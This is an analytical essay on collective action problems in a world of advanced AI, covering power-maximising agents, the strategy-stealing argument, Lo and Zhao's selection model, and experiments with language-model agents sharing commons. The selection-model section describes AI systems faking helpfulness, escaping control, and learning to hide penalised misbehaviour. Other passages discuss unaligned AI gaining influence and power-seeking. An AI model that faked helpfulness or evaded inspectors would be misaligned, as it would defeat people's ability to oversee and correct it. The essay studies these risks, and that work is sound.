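A party that expects someone to organise an agreement might also change what it wants. It can alter its AI system, or its own mind if that becomes possible, so that it no longer cares about the ideal. The organiser will then leave the party out because it would refuse to contribute, and the party gets the 10.99, as measured by its original values. If every party does this, there is no agreement. The organiser could promise to include everyone who ever cared, but then the organiser and the parties would race to commit first.

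*Optimal altruism in public good provision* models a related incentive. Its players are generous but rational, and they know that others will give less if they give more, so it is almost always best for them to act more selfishly than they feel. An owner who wants less poverty might therefore benefit from making their AI system less generous than they are.

Forethought's preferred solution is a government that can tax people for the ideals they vote for. It also considers one way the problem might solve itself. Some decision theorists hold that a party should treat its own choice as evidence of what others who reason alike will choose. In the case of the 1,000 nobles, a noble who reasons this way would find giving worthwhile if deciding to give raised its estimate of each other noble's chance of giving by about 10 percentage points. Forethought applies the idea to civilisations too far apart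 ever to meet, where it might encourage very large contributions. But a party that considers only what its own contribution causes will still not give.

These problems depend on what people turn out to want. They arise when people share some ideals but not all, since people with no ideals in common would have nothing to fund together, and people who agreed about everything would not need to make a deal. Forethought points out that many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, and such people would not give more even if their gifts did a thousand times more good. Spreading wealth widely can also reduce giving when people can't coordinate, because a single ruler soon runs out of personal wants to spend on, while a billion people each have their own.

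Some evidence suggests that people are less selfish than the simplest models predict. In *Differentiated Public Goods*, Chung (2024) notes that many people contribute a lot to public goods, and that government spending doesn't replace private gifts dollar for dollar. He can explain this by assuming that people care about different public goods. On the other hand, a commenter on *Moral public goods* asked why countries cooperate on pollution, infectious disease and arms control but so little on foreign aid, if ending poverty is an ideal they share. Perhaps fewer people hold that ideal than say they do.

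The mechanism is familiar from charity and taxation, and the problem already exists. Forethought's larger claim, that this problem could determine how people use whole galaxies, is much less certain. An agreement could also be harmful if most people shared the ideal of punishing wrongdoers very severely.

### Copying minds until each earns little

Human populations usually take decades to double. But digital minds could be copied as quickly as someone can supply the hardware to run them, so the population could keep up with even very fast economic growth.

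Suppose a million digital minds each earn 10 a year and cost 1 to run. Whoever makes a copy keeps what it earns above its running cost. Each mind earns what the last one adds to output, and this wage halves whenever the population quadruples. With 25 million minds, the wage is 2, and together they have 25 million left after paying their running costs. With 100 million, the wage is 1 and they have nothing left. But at 25 million, another copy still earns its maker 1. It also lowers the other minds' combined earnings by 1, and the maker bears almost none of that loss, so copying continues until the wage falls to 1.

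The minds would do better to agree on a limit of 25 million. If they cared more about the income of each mind than about the total, they would set it lower. They could also require anyone who makes a copy to first give it enough capital to live on.

Restraint by most families of minds would not be enough to limit population growth. If 999 out of 1,000 families of equal size never made a copy and the last doubled its numbers every month, it would outnumber all the others combined within ten months. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises a scenario in which competition among uploads (digital copies of human brains) leads to a population made up mostly of short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people.

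But falling wages raise the income of those who own land, energy and computer chips. In the example, these owners gain 50 million as the population grows from 25 million to 100 million, while the minds lose only 25 million. The collective action problem is therefore among the minds and anyone else who lives on wages, and the owners have no reason of their own to stop the growth. They could compensate the minds and still gain, but they would do so only under a rule or a bargain. If the minds owned the land and energy from the start, they would keep this income, though each new copy would want a share.

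People also disagree about whether the crowded world is worse. If a mind that earns just enough to run still has a good life, someone who judges worlds by their total welfare might prefer 100 million such minds to 25 million richer ones.

No one can upload a human brain yet, and no one can reliably predict when it will be possible. Companies already run many copies of AI models, but it's disputed whether these have welfare that low pay could damage. If they don't, a fall in their earnings matters only to their owners. The arithmetic of how more workers lower wages is old and simple, so most of the uncertainty is about whether digital minds with interests will exist and who will be allowed to copy them. If such minds exist, wages could fall within years instead of generations.

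### Needing people less

Ordinary people have some influence even where they have few formal rights, because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this influence step by step as AI takes over their work, without any AI system seizing power. Firms gain an advantage over competitors by replacing staff with cheaper AI systems, and states gain one over rivals by relying on machines, as in Critch's story of the production web. Replacing one worker hardly changes how much a society depends on its people, but the effect could be large once most jobs are gone.

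The law may not prevent this. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes an argument that where laws are weak, companies can even have a legal duty to harm people if doing so would profit their shareholders. An aligned system would carry out that duty for the company it serves.

One reply is that people will be well protected because they own capital and aligned AI systems could represent each of them cheaply and in detail. An AI system could invest as well for a pensioner as for a bank, attend every shareholders' meeting and read every proposed law. People who save as much as others would then roughly keep their share of wealth and influence, even without wider agreement. Even on this view, there could be some damage along the way. For instance, industry on Earth might grow until its waste heat threatened the oceans, because anyone who held back would fall behind. But protecting people through such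 a period might cost little compared with the wealth the growth created.

How convincing this is depends on what people own. Suppose one person earns 40 from work and 10 from capital, and another earns 50 from work alone. If the economy then grows 100-fold and wages disappear, the first person has 1,000 and the second has nothing, however loyal their AI systems are. The second needs a share of the capital or a public income. Paying everyone on Earth $10,000 a year would cost about $80 trillion, well over half of what the world economy produces today. The world could afford that after a 100-fold expansion, but the period before then would be difficult.

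Owners also depend on someone to enforce their rights. An AI system can tell its owner that a new law is unjust, but a government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to listen to them. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes the best existing plan as essentially asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold. So the reply explains how owners could keep their wealth in a state that respects ownership, but not why every state would continue to respect it.

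Competition among states might push them the other way. In *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), Morgan MacInnes, Allan Dafoe and others argue that rivalry strongly influences how well states treat their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes their line that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." Dafoe argued in 2015 that economic and military competition limits what societies can become, even when each can ignore it for a while.

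The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays about AI and the power of ordinary people, describes a model in which many kinds of society are technically possible, but only the more competitive ones survive. Suppose a state needs a strength of 7 to survive, and the best society that is strong enough gives its citizens a welfare of 6. A new technology might allow a society with a strength of 9 and a welfare of 8. States would adopt it, and their citizens would be better off. Another technology might instead make two new societies possible, one with a strength of 8 and a welfare of 10, and the other with a strength of 9 and a welfare of 3. Citizens would prefer the first. But once one state chose the second, its rivals would also need a strength of 9 to survive, and welfare would fall to 3 everywhere.

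AI might reward states whose citizens are healthy, educated and free to experiment, or it might reward states that can do without such citizens. At the workshop where MacInnes presented the argument, Fazl Barez listed features of AI that could help authoritarian governments. According to Schaeffer's notes, they include collecting data on a vast scale, making decisions with no person involved, and acting too fast for democratic oversight.

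Schaeffer was unimpressed by MacInnes's talk and couldn't tell whether it was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. Its conclusion, as he recorded it, applies under "sufficiently competitive conditions". The conclusion is hard to test unless someone can say how much competition is sufficient.

Whether welfare survives competition may depend partly on the number of competitors. Liam Patell argued in his rebuttal that two states with no other competitors have an equilibrium in which it does. A simple example, separate from his model, shows how this could work. Suppose each of two states gets 10 a year while both treat their citizens well, and 7 a year if both sacrifice their citizens' welfare for strength. If only one sacrifices welfare, it gets 14 for a year until the other follows, after which both get 7. A state then does better by treating its citizens well if it values next year's income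 at least 57 per cent as much as this year's.

If the other state takes two years to notice and respond, that figure rises to 76 per cent. A result for two states may not carry over to twenty, partly because changes may be harder to spot among many states, and each state might leave it to others to respond.

Even two states might not reach the better equilibrium, because sacrificing welfare is also stable in the example if each expects the other to do it. The threat to follow works only if the state that held back survives the year in which it is weaker, since it can't respond if its rival conquers it first.

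## What if competition rewards parties that want no agreement?

Two states that each spend 50 a year on arms would both be better off if each spent 5, so they have something to negotiate about even if they never reach a deal. But if one of them wants arms and territory for their own sake, a treaty that shrinks its arsenal takes away what it wants, so it has no reason to sign.

In the talk that opened the first post-AGI workshop, Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that he thinks people too often blur, naming "Meditations on Moloch" as an example. The first is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Everyone would welcome an agreement, but making one that holds is difficult. The second is that parties with good values can lose ground because of what they value. This can happen without any waste, and the winners may not want anything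 to change. Carlsmith's clearest example is an agent that wants growth and resources for their own sake. He first called such agents "locusts", then suggested the less insulting "power-maximisers".

The arms example shows what a power-maximiser does to its rivals. The two states divide 200 a year in proportion to their spending on arms, and each starts by spending 50 and receiving 100. One then puts everything it receives into the next year's arms, so it spends 100 in the second year. The other's best reply is to spend about 41, which leaves it with 17 after paying for its arms, down from 50. In the third year the first state spends 141, and the other can keep at most 5. As the first state's spending approaches 200, the other eventually does best to give up.

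It could keep its half of the benefits by copying its rival and spending 100 every year, but that would leave nothing for its citizens. Bargaining doesn't help either, because a treaty needs terms that both sides prefer to the contest. If one side cares only about its share of the 200, any terms that improve its position reduce the other side's share.

Some power-maximisers would still make deals. If two of them faced a war that would destroy half of what they were fighting over, both might prefer to divide the whole peacefully. Agreement becomes impossible when a party cares only about its position relative to others, or when the destruction is part of what it wants.

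Power-maximisers could appear even in a world of aligned AI systems. A ruler might want power for its own sake, and an aligned system would pursue it for him. A company that promotes whoever expands it could come to treat growth as its purpose. Carlsmith describes a general tendency towards power-maximising, which arises because a party that values money or territory for its own sake isn't tempted to spend it on anything else.

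### Copying a rival's strategy

The main reason to expect good values to compete successfully is the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. The name comes from a proof that in games such as noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if she were second. An extra mark on the board never hurts, so she would always win too, which is impossible because both players can't win the same game.

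*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applied the idea to AI. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. Divide the people into 99 equal groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI on average, so people should keep 99 per cent of the influence over the future. Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor.

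Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. They can fight, trade and expand in the same way while the competition lasts, and differ only in what they finally do with their resources.

The assumption can hold even if people can't compete as workers. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work but serves the parents' values. In the same way, AI systems could do nearly all the work for the sake of what people care about. Carlsmith thinks human labour will become hopelessly uncompetitive, but he treats the fate of human values as a separate question.

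Even if a good strategy exists, people may not find it in time. If a hostile system's best plan is an unannounced first strike, people could match it only by first striking a system they might not know about.

### Where copying fails

Unlike the utilitarian and the paperclip machine, a power-maximiser doesn't want to keep resources for later use, which could give it an edge in the race for space. It might burn most of a galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one, which would make no sense to either of the others. If it and a rival set out in opposite directions, the extra speed would gain it only about 3 per cent more space. If they were heading for the same galaxies and the first to arrive could hold them, the power-maximiser would get them all.

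Much depends on whether defending settled territory takes few resources. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought this about 80 per cent likely, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances. The reader estimated that ignoring power-maximisers would lose about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about how wars in space would go. If attackers had the advantage, peaceful parties would have to arm against a rival that enjoys building weapons.

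Moral constraints are a more familiar handicap. A party that refuses to lie can't copy a rival whose success depends on lying. If the most effective strategy involves exploitation or tyranny, a party that copies it does the harm it wanted to prevent. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith considers that thin evidence about all possible political systems. Unlike a rival made up only of machines, a party that cares for biological people also has to keep them fed and safe, and its enemies can threaten them.

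Making sure that one's successors share one's values also takes effort that could go into growth. Suppose two lineages of AI systems start out equal and could each double in size every generation, but one spends a tenth of its effort on checking its successors and so grows only 1.8-fold. After 20 generations, the careful lineage has about 11 per cent of the total. If better tools reduced checking to a hundredth of its effort, it would have about 45 per cent. The careless lineage may not get what it originally wanted, because its descendants' values have drifted, but the careful one still ends up with the smaller share.

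Competition can reward carelessness in other ways. A party that launches its probes without stopping to think may arrive first, even if it would regret the decision on reflection. Some values may also be easier than others to spread by persuasion.

Carlsmith admits that this way of testing the assumption is a little unfair, because he can pick any rival he can imagine. The rivals that actually appear will come from a much narrower range, and some will have handicaps, such as weak subjects to protect or tactics they refuse to use. There is also no single ranking of competitors, because the winner can depend on the setting, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

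An agreement can help with some of these failures more than others. A rival that lies because it benefits from lying might accept inspections that stop both sides from lying, if it also gained from the deal. An honest party would then lose less by being honest. Setting an example can also help, since some rivals will hold back once they see others do so. But holding back against a power-maximiser that can't gain from any deal only puts a party at a disadvantage, like cooperating with a program that always defects.

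It is also uncertain how bad a world of power-maximisers would be. They would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would not be mindless replicators. If any mind that models itself is conscious, such a world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Carlsmith is less hopeful that it would contain pleasure, beauty or kindness to the weak. He thinks a very bad result is plausible enough that people shouldn't simply let such a world come about.

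### Can competition produce good values?

In a keynote at the San Diego workshop in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge challenged the idea that competition erodes good values. He pointed out that plankton compete extremely harshly in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. If competition always favoured a single best design, one kind of plankton should have replaced all the others, yet the oceans contain an enormous variety. Many kinds survive because an organism that puts more energy into one ability has less for the rest, and because every successful species creates openings for others.

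A type of agent can also lose its advantage as it becomes more common. Suppose ruthless agents each earn 10 a year while they are rare, but their income falls steadily as they spread and others learn to guard against them, down to 2 if everyone is ruthless. More cooperative agents always earn 6. The ruthless agents then stop spreading when they make up half the population, because at that point both types earn the same. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compares it to a coalition that forms against whoever is winning.

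He argues that human values have a similar origin. A group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight among themselves, so competition favoured affection and loyalty. Anger and envy helped groups punish members who took more than their share. Later societies turned these drives into ideals such as justice and honour, which allowed much larger groups to cooperate. If competition produced these values in humans, it might also produce values we would recognise in a society of competing AI systems.

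Millidge says this depends on several conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, since a dictator doesn't have to cooperate with anyone. They need opportunities for mutual gain, good communication, and enough memory for reputations to matter. They must also face some risk that others will cheat, because many human values exist to prevent cheating. Finally, their ability to calculate must be limited. People follow rules such as "thou shalt not steal" partly because they can't work out in each case whether stealing would pay. An AI system that could work this out might not need the rule.

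AI systems might not meet these conditions. Their power could become very unequal, and two systems that each want only one thing, such as paperclips or staplers, have less to trade than people with many interests. But AI systems may also be able to read one another's thoughts, remember every betrayal and merge, which could make them far better at cooperating than people. Millidge imagines them forming "super-minds", as single cells once formed animals. A super-mind that had to attract members would need values with broad appeal. It would also face something like cancer if some of its parts began to multiply for their own benefit.

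Several commenters on the talk thought the speaker expected too much convergence. One wrote that evolution could have produced sociable tool-users whose instincts differ from human ones as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Another saw no reason why coalitions of machines would include people or machines with any experience of their own. He noted that companies have reputations and keep contracts, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. A third pointed to how people have treated other animals, which had much less power.

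The most probing objection distinguishes friendship from behaviour that is merely useful. A person who values a friend for the friend's own sake stays loyal even when loyalty no longer benefits them, but a system that has only learned that loyalty is useful will drop it when circumstances change. A defender of the talk conceded much of this, replying that competition produced goodness in human evolution but doesn't always do so, and that the resulting cooperation need not involve humans.

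For many collective action problems, it matters little whether parties cooperate out of real friendship or because it is useful to them. If ten factories keep a river clean because cheating would leave them worse off, the river is still clean. The motive matters most to those who have nothing to offer in return, which could include most people once machines do the work. Millidge gives good reasons to expect strong competitors to cooperate with each other, but much weaker reasons to expect them to be kind to anyone else.

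### A model of selection among AI systems

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this dispute mathematically. Their model contains lineages of AI systems, such as the many copies of one family of models. Each copy can either put all its resources into making more copies or use a fraction *c* of those resources to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call a copy that provides the service "aligned", but "helpful" is a clearer word, because providing the service is different from doing what a principal wants. Systems that multiply faster become more common, whether or not any of them wants power.

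People can influence the outcome because AI systems sometimes fail together and then need someone to restore them. In each generation, a shock such as a fault in shared software hits every copy at once with probability *p*. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. The systems can also repair themselves, and *h* is their capacity to do so divided by people's capacity to restore them.

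A lineage does best in the long run by maximising its average logarithmic growth, since one collapse can wipe out many generations of gains. If people offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

where *s* is above one half, a negative result means 0 and a result above 1 means 1.

Suppose shocks hit one generation in 20 and helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources. If people never make mistakes and the systems can't repair themselves, *f* is 0.5. A lineage of only selfish copies would grow fastest until the first shock and then disappear. A lineage that is helpful half the time gives up only 5 per cent of its growth in normal generations and survives the shocks.

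Small changes weaken this insurance. If people judge correctly 95 per cent of the time, *f* falls to about 0.45. If the systems can also do a fifth as much repair as people can, *f* falls to about 0.24, and it reaches zero if they can do a little over two-fifths as much. Even when the systems can't repair themselves, selection favours no helpfulness at all if people judge correctly less than about 74 per cent of the time.

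Selection can also undo AI systems' dependence on people to restore them, which makes helping people worthwhile. Once investing in self-repair protects a lineage with fewer resources than helping people does, selection abruptly switches to favouring self-repair, and helpfulness disappears. The same can happen without new technology as the number of AI systems grows, because they have to share people's limited capacity to restore them.

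People may also face a public-goods problem in keeping AI systems helpful. Someone has to find out which systems are helpful, and this takes effort, while everyone enjoys the benefits. In Lo and Zhao's model, if people who judge the systems carefully get nothing extra for it, they become steadily rarer until the systems have no reason to help. If they keep some of the benefit for themselves, careful judgement can survive, but only once enough people practise it.

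Some helpfulness may still not be enough to keep the human population from shrinking. If a selfish copy harms people as much as a helpful one benefits them, and AI's influence keeps growing with its numbers, people need more than half of what AI does to be helpful. A helpful share of 0.24 would then shrink the human population, provided the AI population could outgrow people without their help. Systems that can't repair themselves at all are less dangerous in the model, because when the human population declines, theirs eventually does too.

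However, selection in the model favours complete helpfulness if people reward helpful systems in normal times as well, and the extra reward makes up for what they lose by helping. In the example with 95 per cent accuracy, this takes a reward worth about 11 per cent of a copy's normal output.

Punishment is less dependable. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which inspectors misjudge one system in ten, and in which helping slows a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness by 15 per cent and escaping control by 20 per cent. Genuinely helpful systems then do best only if the penalty for selfishness reduces a system's growth by between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty favours open selfishness, while a stronger one favours faking, because honest systems suffer when inspectors misjudge them and good fakers don't. They also cite experiments in which trainers penalised AI models for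 visible misbehaviour and the models learned to hide it.

The effects of control may also fade quickly after it ends. If helpfulness puts systems at a 5 per cent disadvantage in each AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in each human one, the ratio of fully helpful systems to selfish ones falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value within one human generation, unless the helpful systems receive special treatment.

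Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows the true values. The model leaves out systems that plan ahead and companies that decide which systems to copy. It also assumes that copies of the same lineage act independently. If they acted as one, mixing helpful and selfish behaviour would no longer protect the lineage, and selection would generally favour one or the other.

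In the model, people are also a single group that rewards whatever helps people in general. In a world of aligned systems, each owner would restore the systems that had served them, even if those systems had polluted everyone else's river. An owner could judge very accurately which systems had served them and still make a choice that may be bad for humanity. The model supports Millidge's claim that competition can favour helpful behaviour, but only while someone arranges for helpful systems to get something that selfish ones don't.

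### Who would restrain a power-maximiser?

Peaceful parties can't make a deal with a rival that gains nothing from peace, but they can agree with one another to stop it. Stopping it is itself a public good, so each party may stay out of the coalition and hope that the others will stop the rival without its help.

Millidge expects such coalitions to form, because other agents have strong reasons to band together against anyone who builds a paperclip maximiser. He therefore favours aligning as many AI systems as possible, with values that overlap even if they aren't identical. Such a coalition is plausible while the danger is visible and the power-maximiser is still small, but if it waits too long, the power-maximiser may have become stronger than the coalition.

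Carlsmith's answer is to stop some kinds of competition before they start. A society could forbid anyone to create power-maximising agents, or limit military build-ups, reproduction and the settlement of space. A single authority could do this most reliably, since it wouldn't depend on voluntary cooperation and could act while a dangerous party was still small. Some limits might be necessary anyway, for example to stop people from creating minds to torture. And if physics allows a weapon that one small group could use to destroy everything, a single unpoliced region is enough to bring disaster, even with a balance of power among the large parties.

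Carlsmith finds this prospect frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to suppress future rivals could become a tyranny. It could also be incompetent, or protect its friends from newcomers, as guilds and monopolies do, until learning and experiment stopped. People who ask for more control usually imagine the version they would like, but they may get a different one.

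The authority might not even work. It would have to foresee which values will prove too competitive, while leaving people free to learn and change. Its own departments and AI systems would still compete, and those that sought power could rise within it. Even a civilisation that restrained itself perfectly could lose to an unrestrained one from elsewhere, although Carlsmith guesses that no other civilisation is close enough to meet.

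The choice between open competition and central limits depends on how likely each is to go wrong, as some invented figures show. Suppose open competition is worth 100 if no power-maximiser wins and nothing if one does. Central limits always prevent a power-maximiser from winning, and they are worth 95 if the authority governs well but only 20 if it becomes a tyranny. If a power-maximiser has a one in five chance of winning under open competition, open competition is worth 80 on average, and the limits are better only if the authority is more than 80 per cent likely to govern well. If a power-maximiser has an even chance of winning, the authority need only be more than 40 per cent likely to govern well. People who agree about what would be good can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how likely each danger is.

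**The case for many systems.** In *Plural AI*, the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He was born under a dictatorship in Egypt and grew up with family stories about a government that routinely lied. He compares AI to the printing press and the internet and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He notes that Pope Alexander VI warned in 1501 that printing could spread serious evils and that the Church had to keep full control of the presses. Naam thinks the pope had good reason to fear for the Church, but not for the world.

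On safety, Naam argues that defenders need good tools as much as attackers do. If only a few organisations have powerful AI, the rest have to wait for help with fixing their own weak points. He expects attacks on software to get worse in the near future, because attackers adapt faster, but he thinks defenders have the advantage in the long run. He would also like developers to use one another's AI systems to check their own. He thinks even a few competing companies with closed models would be much safer than one, and that models anyone can download and run would further reduce the danger of monopoly.

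Having many systems also gives people more chances to correct mistakes than having a single ruling system, which has to be right from the start. If one of a thousand systems has bad values, the others can contain it and its developers can do better next time.

Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that one AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. So his disagreement with those who want central control is partly about facts, such as whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage. Most of his examples are about break-ins, censorship and monopoly. A power-maximiser might do none of these things and simply save more, expand faster and buy what others sell, which better security for everyone wouldn't stop.

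There are options between these two positions. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested forbidding power-maximisers but allowing all other values, and Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values caused it. Another audience member said that targeted limits on competition sound much like what liberal democracies have done with capitalism. Carlsmith didn't really disagree, and said that the true answer is sometimes boring.

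A narrow rule would still be hard to apply, because parties that want power for its own sake are unlikely to say so. An ambitious company may look the same from outside whether it hopes to cure diseases or just to grow. A rule about conduct, such as a limit on how much of a vital resource one party may hold, avoids having to judge motives, but it also restricts parties that would use the resource well. Superhuman inspectors could judge motives better, but a system that can detect a wish for power before anyone acts on it could also be misused to identify people who want to change the government.

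States could also restrain one another without a common authority. Under proposals for mutual deterrence, each state would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, for example by disabling its data centres, if the project seemed about to give that rival dominance. Suppose a state would gain 60 units if its bid for dominance succeeded and lose 40 if others sabotaged it. It does better to hold back if it thinks sabotage is more than 60 per cent likely.

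A power-maximiser can make the same calculation in terms of power instead of welfare. A threat can therefore restrain a party that no peaceful bargain would attract, as long as the party cares about keeping what it has. A party that wants to consume as fast as possible and doesn't mind being destroyed later would go ahead despite the threat.

The other states must be able to detect the project, which is difficult if it looks like a medical data centre or if its computers are scattered around the world. They must also be willing to act. A state that sabotages the project risks retaliation, so each would rather leave the job to another, and the rival may count on that. A false alarm could also start the war that the threat of sabotage was meant to prevent.

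Deterrence also does little to prevent slow growth, since no single year of faster investment justifies an attack. It lasts only while sabotage remains possible. If the leading state's AI systems are about to make its data centres impossible to attack, its rivals, like Powell's declining power, have a reason to strike while they still can.

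## How do groups of AI systems behave in experiments?

The common fund, river and arms race examples assume that each party always chooses what is best for itself. Nobody can yet test superhuman systems in these situations, but researchers have given groups of current language models a simulated lake, energy reserve or common fund to share and recorded what they did. Some groups behaved as this assumption predicts. Others ended up worse off than selfish parties needed to be, and a few cooperated far more than selfish parties would.

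### Draining a shared reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four AI agents manage the supply of four small electricity producers. Each agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) every night but had only 7.25 left over from the day, so it was 2.75 short. It could draw the rest from a shared reserve or the public grid, or cut its use. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full. It refilled fastest when half full and not at all when empty.

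In the main experiment, the researchers varied only how fast the reserve renewed. At the fastest rate, a half-full reserve gained 13.75 kWh a day, more than the four agents' combined shortfall of 11 kWh. At the slowest, it gained only 9.17 kWh. Four agents drawing 2.75 kWh each would then slowly drain the reserve, but if each drew about 2.3, it would stay roughly half full. So each agent had to give up less than half a kWh a night to avoid losing the whole 2.75 later. A single far-sighted agent could also have kept the reserve steady by drawing only about 0.9 kWh while the others drew 2.75 each, but it would have been the only one to cut back.

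Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity supply going and a warning that heavy use of the reserve could leave less for the whole group later, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents couldn't talk to one another or see one another's past withdrawals, and they didn't know that a run lasted 24 rounds. All four agents in a run used the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, and each version ran ten times with each model.

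When the reserve could renew enough to cover what the agents lacked, all three models kept it at least half full, except that Gemini fell short of that level by an average of 0.5 per cent in one version. In the milder of two versions with scarcity, the average shortfall below the half-full level ranged from 13 per cent with GPT to 36 per cent with Grok. In the harshest version, it ranged from 39 to 58 per cent, and the agents almost emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. The consequences came late, as the agents needed more than nine-tenths of their grid electricity in the last 12 rounds.

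Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely selfish agents would do. If such agents valued the next round's supply at 94 per cent or more of the present round's, they preserved the reserve even in the harshest version. At 90 per cent they drained it about as badly as the models did. Even a selfish owner, if patient, would therefore have wanted its agent to hold back. This differs from the common fund, where each party does best by keeping its unit however far ahead it looks.

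That comparison covers only selfish agents that follow a fixed rule. It also doesn't show whether the models planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve renews or failed to anticipate one another. When the researchers had the models reason at greater length in the harshest version, Gemini's shortfall fell from 46 to 10 per cent, but GPT's and Grok's did not improve.

### Fishing with and without talks

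*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier simulation, GovSim, that let the agents negotiate. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever is left at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double back to 100, and each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake and catch nothing after that. Two other versions replace the fish with grass for sheep and with clean water in a river that factories pollute.

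Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, running each one five times on each version of the experiment. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6, while most of the weaker models exhausted the resource within a month or two.

After each month's catch, the agents learned how much everyone had taken from the lake and could discuss it. Most discussions ended with a catch limit that the lake could support. When four of the better models were not allowed to talk, overuse rose by about a fifth. Discussion mattered because, when asked in isolation how much to take, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time.

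Groups also lasted four months longer on average when the researchers added a sentence stating how much each agent could take before the resource would shrink if everyone took the same amount. Piatti and colleagues describe this as a form of moral reasoning, in which one asks what would happen if everybody acted that way. But the sentence also contained the correct limit, so some of the improvement may have come from agents not having to calculate it themselves.

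One selfish agent could leave a group much worse off. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents after three months, the resource survived the year in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 to 35. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a large share at first but accepted the group's limit after the others argued with it.

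### Do reasoning models contribute less?

In the lake experiment, stronger models generally did better. A public-goods experiment the following year seemed to show the opposite. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each in each of 15 rounds. An agent could put tokens into a fund that multiplied them by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. With all seven agents in one fund, each token contributed returned only 0.23 tokens to the contributor.

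Each agent first chose between two groups. In one, members could reward or punish one another after contributing. A token spent on a reward gave the other agent one token, while a token spent on punishment took away three. Each agent received a second allowance of 20 tokens for this stage. Including this allowance, each agent would earn 52 tokens in a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed or punished. The instructions didn't give the agents a goal.

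Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. We can therefore use a group's average contribution to calculate what it would have earned without punishment, and compare that with what it actually earned.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Earnings per round without punishment | Actual earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
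| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 |

The five bottom rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and they all gave less than the other four models. Agents running on o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of cases, while models of the older kind never gave so little. One o1-mini agent explained that giving nothing maximised its own payoff, which was correct where nobody could punish it. The researchers based their experiment on an earlier one with people, who gave 18.3 tokens on average, and Llama's contributions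 matched theirs.

But the amount of reasoning doesn't fully explain the results. As its reasoning effort increased, o3-mini contributed more but earned less. At high effort, its agents gave generously but punished so much that they ended with less than if they had done nothing. That result comes from a single run, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Tewolde and colleagues did not find that divide when they told models to maximise their own points in one-off dilemmas. The newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. The researchers suspect this is because developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. The older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but when three players could contribute to a common fund, it gave nothing in about 80 per cent of cases.

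In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Four Anthropic models cooperated 69 to 71.5 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5 to 6.3 per cent of the time. But Anthropic's models don't cooperate under all rules and instructions, since a Claude model was among those that defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-off dilemmas.

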